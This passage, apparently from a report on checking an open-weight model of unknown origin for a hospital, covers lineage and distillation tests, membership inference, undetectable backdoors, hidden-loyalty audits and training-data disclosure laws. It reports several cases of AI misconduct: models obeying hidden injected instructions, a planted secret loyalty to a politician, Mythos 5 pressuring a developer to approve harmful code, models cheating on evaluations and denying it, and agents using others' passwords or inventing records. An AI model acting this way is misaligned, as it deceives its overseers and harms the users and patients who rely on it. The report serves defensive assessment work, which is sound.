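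Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts, they identified 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches they reported were correct. They achieved similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which known models tend to disagree.

Most of the remaining errors come from the definition, because unrelated models can agree for reasons other than descent, such as similar training data. With more prompts, these weaker resemblances also become statistically significant. On the more varied of the two collections, the share of correct matches fell from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from that collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. The hospital should therefore include other medical models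 among its controls, since two unrelated medical models may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general one.

The format of the prompt can also affect the first token. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by using multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the parent answers confidently and wrongly, with the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and discards those where an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. Scholars similarly trace copies of old manuscripts by the variants they share.

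In one example, the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched the parent on 10. The difference was much smaller with randomly chosen questions, where the chat version matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

To use Stemma, the assessor asks each of the 40 questions with the options in four orders, calculates the share of the 160 replies that match the parent's answers, and compares this score with the scores of unrelated models. Stemma has no formal null hypothesis and produces no p-value. Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones.

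They also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Stemma reached 0.967. The test by Nikolić and colleagues reached 0.556 on the same pairs, mainly because many parents received plain text while the suspects received chat-style prompts. When every model received plain text, the Nikolić test scored 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965.

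If these error rates hold for the hospital's model, a match is about 88 times as likely for a true parent as for an unrelated model. If the hospital already saw a 10% chance that a particular model was the parent, a match would raise that to about 91%. But if it had no particular model in mind and tested 100 unrelated ones, it should expect about one false match.

Both methods assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to defeat them. Stemma's questions come mostly from MMLU, a public benchmark, so a trainer who knew this could train the model to answer such questions differently. Zhang and colleagues advise against attributing a model or taking action against its trainer based on a match alone.

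### Using the order of the parent's data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether one model descends from another by using the random order of the parent's training data, which an unrelated model cannot share. They object to judging descent by similar outputs because they found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent and its derivative.

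Models retain recent training text better than older text. If a suspect model was derived from a parent model, it should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to passages that came late in the parent's training. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, including the shuffling of its data. The test statistic is the rank correlation between each passage's position in the run and the probability that the suspect assigns to it. If the parent's trainer shuffled the data, the p-value is exact, however similar the two models' training data is.

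Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of models with public training data, and got p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. They used passages totalling 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The correlations were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, and were clear only over many passages.

The same idea can work when the assessor has only text that the suspect model generated, such as posts from a social media account. The assessor can count how many eight-token phrases the text shares with each batch of the parent's data, and check whether later batches share more. This requires a lot of text. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the typical p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After further training equal to 10% of the model's original run, the p-value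 with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.044.

An assessor with less text can repeat the last part of the parent's training several times with the data in different orders. If the text came from the parent, the parent should assign it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, for which suitable copies already existed, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working once the suspect had been trained further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

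The suspect model's trainer does not have to cooperate, but the parent model's trainer has to supply the order of its training data. It may be glad to if it believes somebody has copied its model. A company that wants to keep most of its data secret could release the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Looking for particular texts

The hospital is more worried about stolen patient records than about the parent. Membership inference means testing whether a passage was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. The evidence so far suggests that this works poorly on large models.

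*CheckMIABench* (2026) tests methods for telling whether a model was trained on a given passage, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The test used the models at step 97,000, late in their first pass through the data, and drew passages at random from those already seen and those still to come. Because the data were in random order, the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them. Without this precaution, a method can appear to succeed merely because the groups contain different kinds of text. None of the published methods did significantly better than guessing, though some may still work on certain kinds of passage.

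Testers with far more resources do only moderately well. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes an attack in which testers train many comparable models to learn how well a model predicts passages it was and was not trained on. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of data, but results improved for models trained on their data more than once.

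Kuditipudi and colleagues got very strong results from the same Pythia family by pooling many passages. Their 100,000 tokens amount to about 1,600 passages, each of which carries almost no signal alone. The owner of a large collection of texts can also pool evidence, using an approach called dataset inference, which Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute to Maini and colleagues. The owner checks whether the suspect model predicts the collection better than similar texts that the owner has kept private. A hospital whose records had been stolen could try this using similar records that were never taken or shared, but a hospital worried about other people's records would have nothing to compare.

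### Training on another model's replies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on replies from another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading providers forbid customers from distilling their models. The student starts from its own weights rather than the teacher's, so Zhu and colleagues' test treats the two models as unrelated.

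Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect replies from several possible teachers and measure how much better the student predicts each reply than the earlier version does:

score = (loss of the earlier version on the reply) − (loss of the student on the reply)

If the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.2 on one teacher's replies and from 1.5 to 1.45 on another's, the scores are 0.3 and 0.05, so the first is the more likely teacher. Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 students they had trained themselves. They also identified the right teacher for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, out of ten candidates.

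Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder. The method detected distillation in six of the seven public models, and it did not wrongly name another teacher for any of them when the researchers removed R1 from the candidates. But when they set the detection threshold without examples from the teacher in question, the method wrongly named another teacher for 5 of their own 19 students. It also failed completely on the public models when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Many providers of closed models hide that text.

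An assessor often has no earlier version of the student model either. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only replies from the student and the candidate teachers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as adjective-noun-verb. It then checks whether the student's patterns are closer to one candidate's than the general similarity among the candidates would explain.

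They applied it to 12 models that other groups had trained further after distillation from R1. With 200 prompts, it identified R1 as the teacher every time, on both mathematics and conversation. In a separate experiment with newly distilled students, it identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. In that experiment, it made no false matches when the true teacher was missing from the candidates.

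SCOUT became much less accurate when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher, and further fine-tuning sometimes erased the signs of an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result does not rule out distillation. Resemblance is also limited as positive evidence. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that a method for identifying a text's author attributed two students of GPT to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. For models with no known teacher, the method shows only which model family their writing most resembles.

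### Disputes over origin

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, suggested that Solar Open 100B, a model from its rival Upstage, was a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko had found a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale numbers as they pass between layers. According to Digital Today, Upstage was one of five teams competing in a government programme for models trained from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated.

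The figure is not conclusive, because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated models score highly on cosine similarity, the measure Ko used. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8, 1.3) have a cosine similarity of 93%, even though the largest number in each list is in the same position as the smallest in the other. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average. The GitHub analysis *solar vs glm* gives a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model derived from it, and about 0.02 for an unrelated model. It concludes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle the question.

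Upstage answered the next day by disclosing its training record at a public session in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. A test with a proper baseline, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, might have prevented the accusation. But Upstage could answer it quickly because it had kept its records.

Disputes over distillation have relied more on records held by the teacher model's developer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, linking part of a campaign involving more than 15,000 users to people connected with the company (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot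 has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm the later reports about GPT-6 Astra.

Account logs can show that somebody collected replies, but not which model was trained on them. Timing can also matter. The White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its K3 model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports an anonymous commentator's objection that K3 was already in internal testing before Fable had been available for long enough. Moonshot published K3's weights, so outsiders could apply a test such as SCOUT if they had enough of Fable's replies. A match would support Kratsios's claim, but it could also occur if K3 was trained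 on Fable replies that other people had posted online.

### What the finished model cannot reveal

Every test described here requires a specific parent model, teacher model or text to check. If the group started from a private model unknown to the hospital, the hospital cannot identify it by comparison. The hospital also cannot list the training data by testing passages one at a time, because it can test only texts it already has and the results for single passages are little better than guesses. It cannot show that the group used nothing else, because different data sets can produce the same weights.

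A match between two models also doesn't show which one came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Release dates often help, but a trainer may have had a model for months before publishing it.

A trainer could also evade these tests deliberately, though doing so may make the model worse. Three of the Pythia derivatives that largely escaped Kuditipudi and colleagues' test predicted ordinary text much worse than their parents, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3. But their trainers were probably not trying to hide anything, and someone who was might find a less damaging way.

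### What a match gives the assessor

If the hospital finds that its model derives from a well-known open-weight model, it can read what the parent's trainer has published about data, testing and known faults. If researchers have found a security weakness or a harmful bias in the parent, the hospital should check whether its model has inherited it. If the parent is a model like Pythia or OLMo, the hospital can also examine the parent's training data directly.

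The match also reduces what the group has to prove, because the hospital now needs a transcript of only the fine-tuning rather than the whole training history.

Finally, a match can contradict a claim about a model's origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an example among EleutherAI's own models. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped describes its training data as a deduplicated version of a public dataset, but the order of the data in the original version fitted the model far better, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This was presumably a labelling mistake. If the hospital's group had claimed to have trained its model from scratch, an equally strong match with a public model would show that the claim was false. The hospital would then have good reason to doubt the group's other statements, even if a court gave the evidence little weight.

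The group has made no such claim. But if the parent's trainer used ordinary web text, the line about licensed medical text could be true only of the fine-tuning. The hospital still would not know what the group added to the parent, or how the fine-tuned model behaves with patients' notes.

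## Testing a model whose history is unknown

The hospital doesn't need the group's help to test how the model handles patients' notes. Governments now test foreign companies' open-weight models this way, and their results show roughly how much an outsider can learn.

### Evaluations made without the developer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. Z.ai, the company that later tested Ox Alpha anonymously, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no queries to Z.ai, so the company could not see the questions or answer them with a different model. CAISI also repeated two tests whose scores Z.ai had published,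 and its results matched, which ruled out mistakes in its own set-up.

The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, next to those of three American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming tasks) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
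| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 came close to the American models on the public science questions but fell far behind on the private programming tasks. CAISI had found a similar pattern in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. DeepSeek's model matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but only matched one about eight months old on the list of tests CAISI had fixed in advance.

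DeepSeek may have picked the tests that suited its model, or the model may have trained on public questions and their answers. An assessor with the training data could search it for the questions. Without the data, an assessor can write new questions and keep them private, as the hospital can do with its invented notes.

To combine its tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the record of successes and failures, using

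P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Because anyone can download the weights, a second institute can check the first one's findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI put it four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity overall. These rankings go out of date quickly. In July, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was citing a NIST finding that a newer Z.ai model was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

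Assessors can also measure how easily outsiders can manipulate a model. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model reads while doing a task for its user. This matters to the hospital because its files contain letters from outside. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the best American models to follow hidden instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

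A trainer's country or reputation is a poor guide to how its model will behave. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that hidden instructions from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia, one of America's best-known companies. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

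All these results depend on which conditions the testers thought to try. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on CAISI's ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. CAISI found that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI found these differences because language and phrasing are obvious things to vary. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no test for backdoors, which are triggered by a secret condition.

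### Undetectable backdoors

Testers can detect some backdoors in a model, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they cannot detect all of them. A policy proposal in Just Security is therefore only partly right to list the presence of backdoors among the properties of a model that testers can measure.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into fixed categories. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, then sell that service to applicants.

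A backdoor in their definition has two parts. One is a training procedure that produces a model *h*′ and a secret key. The other takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly altered input *x*′ on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell *h*′ from a model *h* that honest training would have produced. In symbols, for every efficient tester *D*,

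| P(*D* accepts *h*) − P(*D* accepts *h*′) | is negligible

A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they can only send inputs and read outputs. Such testers cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

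Even a simple secret condition, such as a five-word phrase, is hard to find by guessing. There are 10²⁰ ways to choose five words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000. A tester who tried a million per second would need about three million years to try them all.

The theorem means that no amount of querying can certify that a model has no backdoor. It does not imply that ordinary models contain backdoors, or that a real attacker would build one this well. Strictly, the proof does not cover models that write text, but a language model acts as a classifier when it answers yes or no, so this exception is not very reassuring.

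The hospital also has the weights, an advantage over the tester in this theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has proved that inspecting the weights of a large language model is hopeless.

By definition, an undetectable backdoor must leave the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, or testers would notice. The hospital's error count is therefore still valid for ordinary notes. To exploit the backdoor, someone with the key must also get an altered text to the model, so the danger depends on who can write what the model reads. The text could come in a referral letter from outside the hospital, but is much less likely to come in a note typed by its own nurses.

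A proof of training would help only if it also covered the random numbers used. In the backdoors that survive full inspection, the trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that the assessor should supply the random numbers or get proof that the trainer drew them properly. The rule of computing the seed from the data, described earlier, serves the same purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verification works best when the client has specified the training and is only renting computing power. It is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise and chooses the method, as the hospital's group did.

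### Audits with and without the training data

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how much an auditor's level of access matters. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that methods for reading the model's internal calculations could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. With one model and four teams, the experiment cannot show how much the data and the weights each contributed.

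Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower kind of hidden behaviour. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 that encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only when the conversation showed that the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. In fresh conversations of that kind, the three main models did this about 70% of the time. Their replies to ordinary requests were almost the same as the original model's.

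The auditors used five fixed methods, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. They tried each method at several levels of prior knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | None |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | None |
| The same, plus the condition that triggers the behaviour | None |
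| The same as in the second row, plus the politician's name | Up to 17%, depending on the model and method |

The top three rows cover 3,150 replies across seven models, with no detections. Once the auditors had the name, direct questions exposed each of the four models with the most concentrated training, in two to five replies out of 30. The other three models had learned the behaviour from data with a smaller share of harmful examples. Even with the name, no method got more than one revealing reply out of 30 from any of them, although the behaviour still appeared in 56 to 65% of suitable conversations.

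An automated auditor that held whole conversations and adapted its questions did no better at these levels. When it was given both the name and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest unaltered model also gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison even when it has been told exactly what to look for. The hospital can use the parent model for this if a lineage test has identified it.

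An audit that finds nothing in either clean or altered models has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a pass gives the hospital no evidence that the model is clean.

Access to the training data changed the result. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random examples from each data set and had a small, inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of examples rated 5 that were poisoned, meaning they taught the hidden behaviour.

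| Poisoned share of the data | Examples rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

These numbers are so small that one example more or less would change the percentages a good deal. Still, one poisoned example is enough to show an investigator what the trainer was doing, and in this experiment it would also have revealed the politician's name, which the auditors needed for their questions.

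The monitor raised two false alarms in every sample, so its precision fell only because there was less poison to find. False alarms would be a serious problem in a large data set. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of clean texts, it would raise two million false alarms in a collection of 100 million. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might write poisoned data that looks harmless to any monitor. Without the training history, the assessor therefore loses its best chance of finding clumsy or heavy poisoning, though having the data would help much less against a careful attacker.

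### Models that recognise a test

Even without a backdoor, a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. This is mainly a concern with the most capable models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has said that an earlier model, Mythos 5, does not always show this awareness in its written reasoning, so testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the cases where the model mentions a test.

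A high rate of test awareness does not show that a model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how testers would judge them. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so test results can still help an assessor choose between two models even if the measured error rates are wrong.

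Having the training records does not settle the matter either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during a UK AISI test, pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognised the test, although Anthropic trained all of the models and has the complete records.

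Asking the model afterwards what it did helps little. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each. All five broke the rules at some point. When asked, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

Reading the reasoning text is more useful, though some models wrote almost nothing at the step in question. In another study, UK AISI examined cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of them, its reasoning text did not match what it presented to the user. An assessor who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning text.

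The best remedy is to make the test the same as the real work. OpenAI replays real conversations with identifying details removed, but admits that simulated replies from tools can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. The hospital's task is easier because its model will run on the hospital's own computers. Staff can give the model real notes as they arrive, so nothing in the notes would mark this as a test. Doctors would write their own summaries as before and compare them with the model's.

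### The limits of a verified history

If the group had supplied a perfect proof of training, the hospital would know which texts went into the model, but not whether they were safe to learn from. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. They also cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker can place poisoned pages in the web collections that trainers use, at modest cost. An honest trainer may therefore train on poisoned pages unknowingly and still produce an accurate training record.

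Those 250 documents would be hard to find even with the full data. In a collection of 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would include one of them about once in 4,000 attempts. The assessor would have to screen every document and then rule out the false alarms. If a trainer added the documents secretly, they might also be among the small additions that transcript checks miss.

Data can also have effects that nobody would expect from reading it. Lamerton and Roger point to research in which models picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data. In other work, backdoors arose from examples that were each harmless on their own, so a program that screens texts one at a time would pass them all.

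Developers with complete records still discover much of their models' bad behaviour by testing. OpenAI knew what data its models had trained on, but it still had to run them to find such behaviour. Its AI agents change tasks and watch how the model responds. These agents have caught models using other people's passwords and keys to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

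A verified history would still help the hospital. It could settle whether the training texts included patient records, which no behavioural test can do reliably. If something went wrong later, investigators could use it to trace the cause. It would also narrow the search for hidden behaviour, because the assessor could start with the strangest parts of the data.

### An order of tests

The cheapest tests come first, since a model that fails them needs no further work.

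1. Run the model on isolated computers and repeat a few of the trainer's published scores. A large difference points to a mistake in the set-up or a false claim.
2. Test the intended task with private material. Include every language, document type and length that real users will supply, and have experts mark the results.
3. Put hidden instructions in some of the documents and see whether the model follows them.
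4. Run a lineage test. If it finds a parent, give both models the same inputs and look into any differences that the declared fine-tuning does not explain.
5. List who might gain from a hidden behaviour and test for each of them by name, with the parent or a similar model as a control. If specialists are available, have them examine the model's internal calculations as well.
6. Let the model work alongside staff on real cases without using its output.

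In the second step, if the model makes a serious error on a share *p* of notes, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 notes without a serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. Even then, a hospital that summarises 50,000 notes a year could see up to 50 serious errors a year. The calculation assumes that the test notes resemble the real ones, and it does not cover inputs designed to set off a backdoor.

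The fifth step can become very expensive. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible beneficiary and triggering condition, with about 20 conversations for each. Fifty beneficiaries and 40 conditions would require 40,000 conversations, plus another 40,000 with the control. The hospital should start with the most likely beneficiaries, such as drug makers and insurers, and check whether their names change what the summaries include.

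### What a clean result permits

Passing all six steps shows that a model does the job well under ordinary conditions. How far an assessor can rely on this result depends on how much damage one rare failure could do and whether a person would catch it in time.

| Stakes | Example | What a clean result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Research on an isolated computer, or drafts that someone will rewrite | Use after the first two steps |
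| Moderate | Summaries that a doctor checks against the notes | Use after all six steps, with regular spot checks and no internet access |
| High | Changing prescriptions or releasing records without review | No use on the strength of tests alone; the assessor also needs a proof of training and outside limits on what the model can do |
| Extreme | Control of a power grid or of weapons | No use of a model from an unknown trainer; even a model with a verified history needs independent safeguards that work if it fails |

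The hospital's plan belongs in the second row as long as doctors check the summaries. If they stop after a few months because the model is nearly always right, the plan moves to the third row and the hospital has to decide again. At first, the hospital should also keep outside letters away from the model, since they are the easiest way for a stranger to reach it.

Until the group shows its own records, the hospital will keep putting the chance that the group used stolen patient records at about 10%, however good the summaries are.

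## Laws and market rules that make trainers produce records

The hospital cannot force the group to show its records, but a regulator, a court or a large customer sometimes can. Some laws require every provider of a certain kind of model to report on its training data. Others let the trainer stay silent but tell the court what to assume if it does. Buyers, hosting sites and insurers can also refuse to deal with a trainer who has no records. The table compares these laws and market rules as they stood in early December 2026.

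| Lever | What triggers it | What the trainer must supply | What refusal can cost | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; loss of the EU market | Providers the regulator can identify, with lighter duties for open models |
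| California's AB 2013 (in force) | Offering generative AI to Californians | A public description of the data sets | The law sets no penalty of its own | Developers, whether or not they charge |
| Darcos bill (France, not yet law) | A civil claim, plus some indication that the trainer used a work | Evidence that it did not use the work | A ruling that it did | Providers of models or systems in France |
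| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | A plausible claim for injury or certain other damage | Relevant evidence that a court orders it to disclose | A presumption that the product was defective | Commercial makers and importers |
| Terms of purchase, hosting or insurance (mostly proposals) | The trainer wants the deal | Whatever the contract requires | The deal | Trainers who need a buyer, host or insurer |

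### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for providers of general-purpose models, a category that covers most large language models. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market, usually the trainer. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all these providers must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) explains that the documentation must cover the training process, the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained and selected the data. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact.

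The public summary is far less detailed than a training transcript. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* quotes the Act's guidance that it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. For text collected from the web, providers name only the domains that supplied the most content. According to Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report to the French National Assembly, large providers list the top 10% of domains, while small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. If each collected text from a million domains, the large provider would name 100,000 and the small one 1,000, so an author whose website ranked 150,000th would not find it on either list.

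Open models are partly exempt. The provider does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative if the model's weights and architecture are public and a free licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

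People who modify an existing model often have no duties under these rules. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification took more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. LoRA fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. So if the hospital's group made its model by adding a LoRA module to a public one, the rules for general-purpose models probably do not require the group to report anything about its medical text.

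The EU AI Act's duties on model providers have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Office can now request documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections, fine the provider and restrict the model's availability in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It sent its first formal requests later that month. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks. This suggests that many providers ignore a reporting duty when nobody enforces it.

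According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, the recipient of a simple request does not have to answer, but can be fined for a misleading answer. Model providers, by contrast, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring a request, according to Mondaq.

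In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a description of their training data on their websites. The description must include the sources or owners of the data sets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The law covers both free and paid systems, and it applies to developers who substantially change a system by fine-tuning it.

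If the hospital's group offered its model to Californians, it would therefore have to replace its general statement about licensed medical text with specific answers, including one about personal information. That would help, because a false answer to a specific question is easier to disprove and harder to excuse. But AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcers would have to rely on more general laws, such as those against unfair business practices. xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets and to speak against their will.

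### Statements instead of proofs

The AI Act and AB 2013 both require a statement from the trainer, similar to a model card but with legal consequences. Neither law requires a proof of training that an assessor could check. A false statement to the AI Office can lead to a fine, but only if the office discovers that it is false.

The AI Office could do more with its existing powers. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that Article 91 lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, which might include logs and checkpoints. However, the list of required documentation does not mention checkpoints or the order of the data, so a provider could comply with the Act and have no useful records to hand over. The office can also evaluate the model directly, but this would have the same limits as other behavioural testing.

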